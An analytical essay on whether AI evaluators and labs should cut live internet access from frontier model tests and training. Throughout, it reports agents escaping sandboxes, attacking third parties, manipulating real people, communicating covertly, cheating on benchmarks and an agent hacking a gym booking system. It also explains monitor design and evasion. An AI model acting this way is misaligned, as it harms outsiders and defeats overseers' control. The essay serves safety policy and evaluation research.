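OpenAI has explicitly adopted this approach. According to IANS, the company says it draws a strict boundary around what an agent may use and builds the infrastructure to enforce it "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". OpenAI now includes its own models' attacks on that boundary in the safety cases (structured arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead) it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed.

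Even this easier check is still hard. InfoCom describes posts on X by an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose role the company had confirmed. He explained in September that training needs access to many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Nearly every post drew five to ten comments telling OpenAI to just unplug the models, which he took as a sign of how little the public understood the work. OpenAI has since announced something fairly close to what the commenters wanted. His point still holds, because a network that thousands of people keep changing can pass a check and fail it a few days later.

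Irregular's misconfigured tests are an example. SC Media's commentary says the firm traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying problem in a single evaluation scenario. It proposes recording the configuration that actually ran in every evaluation, so that an evaluator who discovers a fault months later can tell clients whether their tests were affected. Without a record like this, a cutoff that exists only in the instructions deserves little credit.

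### When the isolation itself fails

The most serious objection to relying on a cutoff is that OpenAI's July and September incidents both began in closed environments. OpenAI had already removed live internet access from frontier training when the September model got online by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses.

OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for weaknesses. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to break out of virtual machines, and a hidden channel through the processor's cache that let agents communicate. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the company's monitors. Yet Business Standard reports that the agents got limited internet access through almost every supporting service. Both statements can be true if the routes were hard to use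 or easy to notice, and in that case monitoring provides much of the protection that people might credit to the cutoff.

A cutoff might even make an agent more likely to try to break out of its sandbox. AISI's agents had internet access and, by AISI's account, none of them tried to break out, whereas OpenAI's agents had no connection and did. The models, tasks and environments all differed, so the comparison is at most suggestive. But the effect is plausible, because an agent that can't download a tool may look for a way past the proxy instead.

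Cutting access still helps. An agent in a closed environment has to defeat a barrier before it can reach anybody, and many agents will fail or never try. Outside contact should also be easier to detect. On an open connection, the Mythos 5 agent's messages to the maintainers looked like ordinary web traffic, and AISI noticed only when the agent used Tor. In an environment with no permitted route out, any outside traffic is a reason to stop the run. But somebody has to be watching for it. In July, OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody has measured how much the cutoff reduces the number of agents that reach strangers, and its value against the most capable models depends on how good the isolation is.

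### Temporary, without a date

All three organisations say their cutoffs will last until something improves, and each will judge for itself whether it has. OpenAI did not say what the improvements would be, according to Engadget.

Measures like this can easily become permanent. AISI's open access lasted so long mainly because it was the default and nobody reconsidered it, and closed access could last for the same reason. The person who signs the decision also has a reason to keep access closed. Everyone will know who approved a restored connection if it leads to another attack, but a dangerous ability missed in a closed test may go unnoticed for years and may never be traced to the missing connection.

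Companies also face pressure to keep their models online. OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching models to browse, and it makes products that depend on browsing. InfoCom reports that Steven Adler's doubts about air-gapping data centres concerned a company doing so alone. OpenAI's cutoff is less strict than an air gap, but a competitor that trains on the live web may still gain an advantage. A company under that pressure could restore access too early, and a condition as loose as "improved safeguards" would do little to prevent that.

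I would expect AISI to stay offline longest, because it has no browsing product to sell. It would be a mistake to fix a date for restoring access, since the controls might not be ready by then. Setting a date to review the decision would take little effort, and it would guard against leaving the decision unexamined out of habit, which is how AISI's connection stayed open before.

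## The case for keeping supervised live access

The opposing view is that evaluators should keep live access and supervise it properly. Hardly anyone defends AISI's July arrangement, in which the connection was open and nobody watched the runs. Most of the people quoted in favour of supervised access spoke in August, two months before the cutoffs, so they were reacting to the incidents and not to the decision to disconnect.

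### Who holds the view, and how far they go

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, makes the most direct case. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that he and others say testers may have to give some models a controlled connection to the internet or to a realistic equivalent. He said evaluators who want to measure a model have to get it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Allowing such connections would be a major shift, because technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation to stop malware samples and unfinished apps from doing damage elsewhere. Lahav is not neutral, given his firm's business and its part in the incidents.

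Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and said the institute was right to disclose the incident, but that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. He was defending only this experiment, and he takes what happened in it seriously. Because similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, he thinks it may be hard to eliminate rather than a quirk of one company's training.

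Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the NCSC, objected in the same article to people lumping together incidents that had different causes, but said, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." If he is right, AISI's main mistake was leaving the agents unwatched. But his rule, "You just don't test without monitoring", applies equally to a closed sandbox, so a supporter of the cutoffs could quote him too.

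Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, defends testing the models more than giving them internet access. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, he says that refusing to test would be "the stupidest thing to do", because attackers will use the models anyway. The same article mentions observers who thought AISI should obviously never have given the models open internet access, particularly after the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator can agree with both Schneier and these observers, since testing can continue after a cutoff.

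Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, argues that models meant for online use must at some point be aligned for it. A developer that wants a model to behave well on other people's websites has to train it to do so and then test whether the training worked, and at some stage that seems to require live websites. Her argument therefore applies to OpenAI's ban on live access in training as well as to evaluations.

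### The argument that closed tests only postpone the risk

Put together, these remarks support an argument in four steps:

1. Attackers and customers will use the models online.
2. A test without the internet leaves this out, so it may understate the risk.
3. Behaviour that no test has brought out will first appear after release.
4. Supervised exposure during testing can therefore be safer overall than no exposure.

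Few people dispute that the models will be used online. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause harm. Those people may soon be able to do this without a developer's permission. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cites AISI reporting that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by four to six months. He expects open-weight models to match the cyber capabilities of the Astra models during 2027, Help Net Security reports.

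Whether a closed test understates the risk depends partly on its result. Zero Energy had no real users for an agent to deceive and no human defenders, yet Haigh called the result a significant step up. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British corporate networks on their own. A simulated target was enough to support that warning. (Help Net Security doesn't report whether the agents could reach the internet during those runs, so the result says less about offline agents.)

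A model that succeeds in a closed test has shown that it can do the task without outside help. If it fails, though, the evaluator can't be sure that it would also have failed with a search engine and a rented server. Losing live access therefore matters most for models that fall just short of a dangerous ability in the closed test, because an evaluator might wrongly clear them for release.

The claim about behaviour has better evidence than the claim about ability. AISI first saw an agent try to manipulate real people in its July test, and a sealed range would have had no real people in it. AISI described the episode as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That description is generous, because the episode was an accident, but the institute did learn something from it. If it had kept the range closed, someone might have discovered the same tendency later, in a product.

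Something similar may already have happened to a customer. Inside AI Policy cites media reports that a person in Australia asked an agent to book a place in an early-morning gym class, and that the agent hacked the gym's system and removed somebody else's reservation, which the user had not asked it to do. Schneier calls this "genie-like behavior", meaning that the agent fulfills a request in a way nobody expected, and he doubts that better prompts can always prevent it.

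The conclusion, that supervised exposure is safer overall, is a claim about total harm, and a simple inequality shows what it needs. Let *c* be the harm that outsiders can expect from live tests. Let *H* be the harm that a dangerous behaviour would do after release if nobody caught it. Let *q* be the chance that a live test reveals such a behaviour, that a closed test would have missed it, and that the developer then prevents the harm. Live testing reduces total harm if

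*c* < *q* × *H*

The argument is appealing because *H* could be very large for a model with millions of users. The weak term is *q*. Hobbhahn says of the unauthorised behaviour that "currently we don't know how to get rid of it", and if he is right, a live test may uncover a problem that the developer can't fix. The developer could still delay the release or restrict what the model may do, and either would count towards *q*. No one has published an estimate of any of the three quantities, so the inequality only shows where the argument could fail.

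It also leaves out consent. If the attack in AISI's incident had worked, a lower total would have been little comfort to the maintainers. Defenders of live access can answer that a release also exposes strangers to risks they never accepted. That is true, but it doesn't excuse doing the same during testing. Martin suggests that clearer civil liability may help with failures in testing. If evaluators had to pay for the damage their agents did, more of *c* would fall on the organisation that chose the risk, which would then have a reason to count *c* honestly.

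### Safeguards on, or safeguards off

The postponement argument assumes that models behave in tests much as they do after release. AISI's July set-up was far from ordinary use, and OpenAI says that such configurations do not show "how models ordinarily behave" in public products. A customer's model keeps its filters and usually has a harmless task. Some of what an agent does in a capability test might therefore never happen in ordinary use, in which case the cutoff would have prevented harm rather than postponed it.

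This objection is strong against some live tests and weak against others. An evaluator who wants to know how a released model behaves when a web form won't load or a page requires payment would naturally test the model as customers get it, with its safeguards on and an ordinary task. Live access seems most useful for this kind of test, because the open web produces situations that no test designer thought of. The risk to strangers is also lower than in a cyber test, though the false police tip shows that it isn't zero.

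Suppose the evaluator wants to know how much damage an attacker could do with a model whose safeguards have been removed. Whether the model would behave well on its own doesn't matter, because the attacker will direct it to misbehave. The evaluator needs to know what the model can do, and can test this on simulated victims. Internet access would still help the model find information and tools, but the test doesn't require the model to be able to reach a real maintainer.

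The combination AISI used in July, with filters off and the whole internet open, is the hardest to defend, even using the arguments for live access. The argument from deployment supports testing ordinary models on ordinary tasks, which is closer to what Anthropic stopped in October than to what AISI stopped.

### Access granted one test at a time

Evaluators can decide on live access test by test, rather than leaving the connection open or cutting it for every test. They write down which question needs a live connection and why stored pages won't answer it. An allowlist then limits the agent to the destinations that the question requires, and a monitor watches the run and can stop it. The evaluators remove access when the test ends.

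AISI's August plan came close to this. OpenAI moved in the same direction that month. It promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests to enable internet access or lower safeguards, and how it agrees on scope, the handling of credentials and the conditions for stopping. Requiring testers to request internet access already makes working without it the default.

Requiring teams to justify live access in writing would show fairly quickly which tests should get it. A team that wants its agent to read the latest security advisories could name the sites and ask for read-only access. A team that wants to see whether an agent can talk a stranger into running malware should not get permission, and would have to recruit consenting participants instead.

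The middle position has a drawback that its supporters seldom mention. Much of the value claimed for live access comes from surprises, and an allowlist prevents many of them by confining the agent to places somebody has already thought about. The Mythos 5 agent's campaign was a surprise partly because nobody had expected it to look for maintainers. A filtered sandbox would still record the agent's attempt to contact one, which is a useful finding and harms no one, but it would not show how far the agent would have gone after a refusal. An evaluator needs a convincing imitation of the maintainer to learn that safely.

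### How much a monitor can carry

Every version of supervised access relies on a monitor that detects trouble in time. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI set a goal of alerting its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal. That is much faster than the days or months it took to discover the incidents, but still slow for an agent that can publish something in seconds. Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 systems in about an hour. If the installations were evenly spaced, seven or eight systems would have installed it before a 30-minute alert arrived.

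A monitor that acts before the agent does avoids this delay. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access, blocks the flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. ANI reports that the company also tested its detection and blocking tools for web access on the October cases, and that the tools stopped all of them. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. It is harder to stop an action that nobody has seen before, or an agent that tries to get around the monitor. To address the second problem, OpenAI has tested monitors against recorded and simulated incidents in which agents tried to evade or disable them, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

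Misconduct is especially hard to detect in cyber tests because nearly everything in them looks like misconduct. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In 10,000 runs with one bad one, it would raise about 100 false alarms and very probably catch the bad run. An evaluator could manage this by stopping and repeating every flagged run, which would mean redoing about 1% of its work. But a 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic, since Irregular finds that existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate attacks. With a monitor like that, evaluators would either stop nearly every run or learn to ignore the alerts.

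The monitor's job is much easier if it can check where an action is directed instead of judging whether it looks hostile. An attack is acceptable only if its target is on the range. Checking destinations settles many cases, but not the Philadelphia one, where the model was supposed to be on the page and only the form it sent was wrong. Supervised access therefore looks most workable when the agent can reach few destinations and do little at each, which is close to a cutoff with a few exceptions.

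### Where the two sides part

Both sides want dangerous models tested, and both want someone watching. They disagree about four matters of fact:

- How much measurement a closed test loses. Lahav thinks an evaluator can't properly gauge a model far from real conditions. Supporters of a cutoff can point to the strong finding from a simulated network, though a model that fails offline remains hard to judge.
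- Whether substitutes suffice. If saved pages, imitation services and consenting participants can stand in for the live web, the case for exposing strangers mostly collapses. If they can't reproduce the surprises, some tests have no safe equivalent.
- Whether offline conduct predicts online conduct. Von Arx's argument is strongest if a model can behave well in a closed environment and badly outside it. It loses much of its force if the same faults show up in both.
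- Whether anyone can trust containment yet. Supervised access requires allowlists and monitors that hold against an agent that is looking for gaps. A cutoff also depends on containment, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but it gives the agent fewer permitted routes to abuse.

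## Which cyber evaluations become harder or impossible offline

How much an offline test fails to measure depends on the kind of test. AISI's sandboxing guidance divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model may use, whether it can break out onto the host machine, and which outside systems it can reach over the network. Cutting internet access tightens only the third. This doesn't affect tests where the agent has everything it needs inside the sandbox, but it rules out tests where the agent has to investigate a real company.

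| Kind of test | Effect of a cutoff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained CTF tasks | Little changed | The evaluator supplies every file and server that the solution needs |
| Finding flaws in supplied code | Little changed | The code and the tools for inspecting it fit on one machine |
| Ranges stocked with their tools | Little changed, at least for strong models | The targets are local, and so is most of what the agent would download |
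| Tasks that need new tools | Harder | The agent has to write the missing tool or do without it |
| Attacks that use current vulnerability information | Harder | Vendors and researchers publish new flaws after the model's training ends |
| Long research | Harder | The agent can't consult manuals, source code or other people's findings |
| Tests on live services, with the owner's permission | Impossible in their real form | The target is on the internet |
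| Reconnaissance (gathering information) on real organisations | Impossible in its real form | The information is spread across live websites |
| Use of outside hosting | Impossible in its real form | The agent can't rent or reach a server outside the sandbox |
| Contact with real people | Impossible in its real form | No message leaves the sandbox |

### Tests that lose little

Anthropic and OpenAI both meant Irregular's CTF tasks to run without an internet connection, so an effective cutoff lets the tests run as intended. Most CTF tasks can run offline if the task's author includes everything the solution needs.

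Finding flaws in supplied code is similar. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a previously unknown memory-corruption flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an attack that ran code on the database server. The flaw affected several release lines, including the latest. A task like this needs the software and a machine to run it on. The evaluator can check afterwards whether anyone had already reported the flaw.

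The best evidence on ranges comes from Zero Energy, because AISI ran it offline. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as saying that it ran all its evaluations on the range "with the internet off". GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. Help Net Security reports that the agents drew on protocol analysis (studying how machines exchange messages), operating-system internals and cryptography, and designed experiments to test their ideas. A model can learn much of this in training and work out the rest from the machines in front of it. These two models did not need a connection on this range, which weakens the claim that only near-real conditions can reveal a dangerous ability.

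Evaluators have to supply an offline range with the tools and services the agent needs, which older designs often got from the internet. Meta's *Autonomous uplift* documents a small range built around a 2024 version of Kali Linux. The attacking machine has internet access partly so that the agent can download tools, and the target has an outward connection partly so that the agent can send stolen data out. An evaluator could install the tools beforehand and add a server inside the range to receive the data. Without these changes, an agent in a disconnected copy of the range may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill.

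### Tests that get harder

When a tool is missing, the agent uses tokens as well as time to work around it. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators often cap their number. A cap that was generous online may be too low offline, where the agent has to write programs it would otherwise have downloaded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million per task that AISI allowed in its narrower cyber tests earlier in the year.

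Attackers also use information about flaws that became public after a model's training ended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", which suggests he expects attackers to exploit them that quickly. An offline agent can't find a new security advisory (a public notice describing a flaw), so the test can't measure how quickly it would turn one into an attack. Zero Energy's systems had only the security updates available before September 2026. By the time AISI published its results in December, software makers had probably announced flaws that were still unpatched on the range. An agent with a search engine might have read about them, but the Astra models had to find a way in without that information.

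The effect of being offline on long research is less clear. Human attackers spend much of their time reading documentation, source code and earlier work on similar systems. The Astra models replaced some of that reading with experiments, which worked because they had a network to experiment on. Nobody knows how much time internet access would have saved them. A model that gave up sooner or had a smaller budget might not have finished.

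### Tests that can't go ahead in their real form

Testing a live service with the owner's permission raises few of the consent problems described earlier. AISI's list of posts includes a July 2026 exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the institute's own research platform. An evaluator measuring a model on a live system like that would still need to connect the model to it.

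Cloud services are particularly hard to include in offline evaluations because an evaluator can't put a commercial provider's real sign-in service, for example, inside a sealed range. Zero Energy runs entirely on simulated company machines, which AISI acknowledges is unusual because most organisations rely on outside providers for sign-in, security tools and other services.

Reconnaissance of a real organisation means finding out who works there, what software it runs and which of its servers can be reached from the internet. An offline test can include a website for an invented company, but the evaluator has to decide in advance what the agent could find there. The test therefore leaves out part of the skill, which is noticing something that nobody planned.

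An offline test can't directly measure whether an agent could get its own outside servers. That ability is important when evaluating what an agent could do without a human. It matters less when evaluating how much the model would help a human attacker, who can rent a server and give the agent the login details.

A cutoff also ends tests in which the agent communicates with real people over the internet. The only legitimate tests lost are those with volunteers.

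Much of what can't be tested offline is the beginning of an attack, when the intruder chooses a victim and gets a first foothold. AISI's published ranges already measured that stage poorly. Mathur stresses the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it, as the models did on Zero Energy. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network. That should help, although the outside will still be simulated.

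### Why a failed offline run proves little

The doubt about failures in closed tests applies to all capability tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability but a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the model's best performance.

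GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in one benchmark. These are flaws in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. With a better scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. An evaluator who had stopped at 5% would have badly underestimated the model, though today's agents may depend less on their scaffold.

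Removing live internet access from an evaluation can produce a false negative, the term *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses when evaluators fail to detect a dangerous capability that exists. The paper is concerned with how much access evaluators get to the model itself, but a missing tool can also cause false negatives.

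Here is an illustrative example with made-up numbers. A range has ten steps, and the agent must complete each one before attempting the next. With all the tools it needs, the agent has a 90% chance of completing any step it reaches. Its chance of finishing the range is then

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or 35%, and it completes an average of 5.9 steps.

Suppose the third step needs a software package that isn't on the machine. Without internet access, the agent can't download it, and if it has no substitute, every run ends by the third step. The average falls to 1.7 completed steps, and the success rate from 35% to zero. The evaluator learns nothing about steps four to ten, even though the agent could do them as well as before.

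Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem and could make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. If the package were available, an agent this capable would fail ten runs in a row only about 1.4% of the time, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the agent was less capable. Without the package, the agent will fail all ten runs however capable it is at the other nine steps.

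A partial workaround makes the error harder to spot. If the agent can write a replacement for the package half the time, it finishes about 17% of its runs. From the score alone, the model would seem half as capable as it is, and no step would look impossible.

Reading the transcripts can help show whether a missing tool caused the failures. If most failures occur at the same step, after a failed download, the evaluator can add the package and run the test again. If they are spread across many steps, a single missing tool is a less likely explanation. Starting some runs partway through a range also gives more information, because one blocked step then doesn't hide how the model performs on later steps.

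AISI can reasonably conclude from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy that the Astra models are better at this task, but not that Sol would also have failed with a search engine and a wider choice of tools.

The distinction matters when a company uses a test to decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company placed Astra at its Critical cyber level because, "with the right tools and access", the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An offline test can show that a model meets that description, but it is much harder to show offline that a model doesn't, since the missing connection may be part of "the right tools and access".

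Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. Evaluators have some advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training, but offline testing denies them internet access, which almost every attacker has.

### Nobody has published the size of the loss

No evaluator appears to have published results for the same model on the same cyber tasks with and without live internet access, so the size of the loss from testing offline is unknown. AISI's incident report, for example, doesn't state how much the connection raised the models' scores.

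To test whether internet access affects results, an evaluator could run one model on one set of tasks with a fixed prompt and budget, and connect half the runs to the internet. This experiment is easy to design, but doing enough runs is harder. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company, in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 solved it in three of ten. If those had instead been one model's results online and offline, with nine successes in 20 runs, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time even if the connection made no difference.

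The cutoffs also currently prevent AISI, Anthropic and probably OpenAI from running the connected half of this experiment. They could still get a rough answer from old transcripts by picking out successful online runs, checking which ones relied on something the agent had downloaded or read, and repeating those tasks offline with the same model. This would miss some effects, since an agent may behave differently when it knows it has no connection, but there is no estimate now, so a rough one would be an improvement.

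### The gain from stopping looked-up solutions

An internet connection can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the model may find the answer online instead of solving the problem. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI searched its old test logs for such cases. CAISI used an AI tool to flag suspicious runs, and people checked the ones it reported as successful cheating.

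CAISI calls the problem solution contamination. It occurs when an agent solves a task with information that the designers didn't intend it to have and that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. The main results were:

- **Cybench.** This benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) has 40 CTF tasks from past competitions, many with solutions that players or organisers have published. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task using an online solution, and one in which OpenAI's older o3 did. It found none for the other models it checked.
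- **SWE-bench Verified.** This benchmark asks agents to fix real faults in open-source software. Across 498 tasks, CAISI found two cases in which o3 looked up a newer version of the code and used the fix it contained. It found none for the other models.

These cases had little effect on overall scores. The three GPT-5 cases could have raised that model's Cybench score by at most 7.5 percentage points, and the two o3 cases could have raised o3's SWE-bench score by about 0.4 points. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases, and the models date from 2025. CAISI also notes that Scale AI, an AI data company, reported agents finding answers on sites that host benchmarks, so the problem isn't limited to one evaluator.

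CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench so that agents could install the software they needed. One way o3 cheated was to install the latest version of the library it was meant to repair and read the corrected code. An allowlist containing only the software repository would still have permitted this. To prevent it, an evaluator would have to offer only versions released before the fix.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that in more recent tests, every model checked for cheating tried it some of the time, and searching the internet for solutions was one of the common methods. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to try more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Claude models got around sandbox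 restrictions. Cutting internet access may therefore prevent more of the cheating by one company's models than by another's.

Blocking online solutions probably improves the accuracy of AISI's published scores less than these findings suggest. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them. For AISI, blocking mainly reduces the time spent checking, which matters when an evaluator has only a few days before a model's release. CAISI says reading every transcript by hand can take too long, while checking only a sample may miss rare cheating.

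Some unfair advantages don't depend on internet access, so they remain when a model is tested offline. A model may remember a published solution from its training. The test environment can also contain the answer, as CAISI discovered when agents found a Cybench flag in a configuration file. In another benchmark, the scoring program gave several models credit for causing the required effect on a server, even though they hadn't exploited the intended flaw.

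Cutting internet access also blocks searches that real attackers would make. Attackers routinely find public descriptions of flaws and use them against unpatched servers. An evaluator who wants to measure that skill needs to allow such searches while preventing the model from looking up competition answers, since copying an answer is little evidence of hacking ability.

An offline success is still more convincing than an online one, because the agent can't have looked up the answer during the test. But false negatives matter more if the evaluator is mainly worried about missing a dangerous ability.

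### Comparing scores from before and after

Evaluators compare new scores with old ones to judge how fast models are improving, and cutting internet access makes those comparisons less reliable. Many of AISI's earlier cyber results probably came from agents with internet access, while its Zero Energy results came from agents without it.

Infosecurity Magazine quotes AISI as seeing a rapid advance since April. That conclusion looks sound, because the newer models solved a better-defended network with less outside help, even allowing for the misconfigured router. But the models and the range both changed between The Last Ones and Zero Energy, and internet access probably did too, so the difference between the two success rates doesn't measure progress.

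A lower score after internet access was cut would be much harder to interpret. It could mean that the newer model was weaker, that it needed the internet, or that an older model had benefited from looking things up online.

The same problem could distort trends. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. If going offline halved the measured length, it would hide 4.7 months of progress. A 20% reduction would hide about a month and a half. These reductions are hypothetical, and AISI's narrow tasks may depend little on the internet. By May the best models were also completing nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI needs harder ones anyway. If it runs all the new tasks offline from the start, it can at least compare later models with one another.

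Testing offline could also distort estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If AISI compared new offline results for open-weight models with old online results for closed ones, the open-weight models could look further behind than they are. Governments could then expect more time to prepare than they have.

The most direct solution is to retest some older models under the new conditions. AISI did something like this on Zero Energy by running GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the two Astra models. This only works while the older models remain available. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need access to a model even after newer versions replace it, so they can repeat earlier tests. Developers that cut live internet access could help by keeping older models available to outside evaluators until those evaluators have offline scores for them.

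## What offline copies and simulated services can replace

Evaluators can restore much of what a cutoff removes by installing tools in the sandbox in advance, storing copies of software repositories and web pages there, and simulating services such as email. AISI has moved towards locally held resources since its July incident, and OpenAI trains its models on a stored version of the web.

In a small example task, a simulated company runs a server program with a known flaw. The agent has to find the public advisory describing the flaw, download a tool that exploits it, and use the tool against the server. Only the search and the download need the internet, because the server runs on the range.

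### Fetching the tool

The simplest substitute for internet access is to put the tools an agent will need on its disk before the run. This works if the evaluator knows which tools those are, but AISI notes that it's hard to predict what tools a model will need during a complex task, or how proficient it will be. An agent that finds an unexpected solution may therefore score lower because it lacks the tools to carry it out.

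An agent without internet access can still install packages from a mirror, which is a copy of a package repository on a server inside the closed network. The evaluator sets the agent's package manager to contact the mirror instead of the public repository, and installation then works as it would online.

The evaluator can copy the whole package repository to a local mirror before the test, then disconnect the mirror from the internet. Alternatively, the evaluator can use a proxy that downloads each package from the public repository the first time an agent requests it and keeps a copy. The proxy takes less work and covers packages that nobody expected the agent to need, but it needs its own internet connection. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a package proxy in July, so a mirror filled in advance is safer for a highly capable model.

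*What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) describes a working example from a consumer product. In ChatGPT's sandbox, Python programs could not make ordinary web requests, but the standard Python and JavaScript package installers could download through curated internal registries. ChatGPT could also use a separate function to download files from certain public addresses. A sandbox with such a function is not fully offline, so an evaluator copying the design would have to decide whether to keep the function.

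In the example task, a package mirror supplies the tool if somebody has packaged it. Researchers often publish code for a newly disclosed flaw on GitHub or in a blog post, and nobody may ever package it. In that case, the agent must write the tool from the advisory unless the evaluator has copied those sources too.

Mirrors also let the evaluator choose how recent the available software is. A mirror with only older versions of a library would have stopped o3 from copying the corrected code, while still letting it install everything else.

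### Finding the advisory

An offline copy of the web needs saved pages and an index that lets a search tool find them by their content. When the agent opens a search result, the browser loads the saved copy.

The offline world described in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* draws on what the company calls "a vast set of indexed and cached web content", according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. Engadget reports that agents keep the browsers, coding environments and computer-use tools (which let a model operate programs) they need for their training tasks. They can communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact.

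OpenAI's statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, says models can still learn to browse, search and use applications without live internet access. Saved pages alone would not be enough for applications, because a program has to respond when the agent submits, for example, a booking form. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, mentions simulated versions of the internet as well as cached copies, so OpenAI has probably built programs that give some of those responses. UNN adds that it is not yet known how well this approach will work compared with letting models use the open internet. OpenAI was still training its frontier models without live access on 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

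A stored, read-only copy of the web also removes one way for agents to cooperate, because they can't leave messages for one another on its pages. Before the restrictions, OpenAI's agents reportedly used obscure websites to communicate.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT customers a similar feature called offline web search. Its advice on using the feature is a useful guide to what stored pages can do, though the training environment may work differently. OpenAI recommends offline search for research on stable subjects, but not for work that needs current information, guaranteed access to a particular page or evidence good enough for an audit. ChatGPT may be unable to retrieve a page that isn't stored, in which case OpenAI suggests uploading the material, pasting the text, trying another address or switching to live search.

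Search Engine Roundtable reports that different pages are refreshed on different schedules, and that results may not show when a page was saved. In the example task, suppose the advisory first listed only older versions of the server program as vulnerable, and its publisher added the current version a week later. An agent reading the earlier copy would rule out a server that it could have attacked. The evaluator can reduce this problem by saving all its pages on the same day and recording the date.

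Old copies are less of a problem if the evaluator updates them just before each test. To measure how quickly a model can turn a new advisory into an attack, an evaluator could save an advisory published that morning, install the vulnerable program on the range and time the model's attempt. The model couldn't have seen the advisory in training. It would miss only information published during the test, which might matter if the test lasts weeks but probably not if it lasts a day or two.

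### When nobody saved the page

A security advisory may link to a researcher's longer explanation, which may link to the affected program's source code. If one of those pages isn't stored offline, the agent has to work without it. Even a large collection will often lack some of the pages an agent needs. If each page has a 95% chance of being stored, and the chances are independent, an agent that needs 20 pages will find all of them only about 36% of the time.

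The evaluator can record every failed request, save the missing pages and repeat the test. This works well for a task that many models will attempt, because the collection of saved pages improves with each round, but less well for a single long run just before a release. The log of failed requests also won't include pages that the agent would have found through a link on a missing page.

Fetching missing pages during a run would fill more gaps, but it would partly undo the cutoff, because a request can carry information out of the sandbox, for example in the web address or search terms. AISI warns that agents may include sensitive information in requests to outside services, either because of a prompt injection or through their own reasoning. A person could approve each request, but this would take a lot of time if the agent reads hundreds of pages.

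Stored pages can still be unsafe to read. OpenAI's offline search may return malicious instructions that somebody planted on a page before it was saved. An agent that follows them can do less damage in a sealed range, and an evaluator may want such pages there. AISI tests how agents respond to hostile web content, and with a saved hostile page, evaluators can give every model the same test.

### What fixed research collections reproduce

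Developers of research agents already had reasons to use fixed collections of web pages. Live searches cost money even when they find nothing useful, and the web changes, so nobody can repeat an experiment exactly. When an agent fails, developers also can't easily tell whether it searched badly or the page had disappeared.

BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for research agents, pairs difficult questions with a fixed set of documents that includes the evidence for the answers. Agents still have to choose search terms, read documents and combine what they contain. Because the designers know which documents matter, they can check whether an agent found them.

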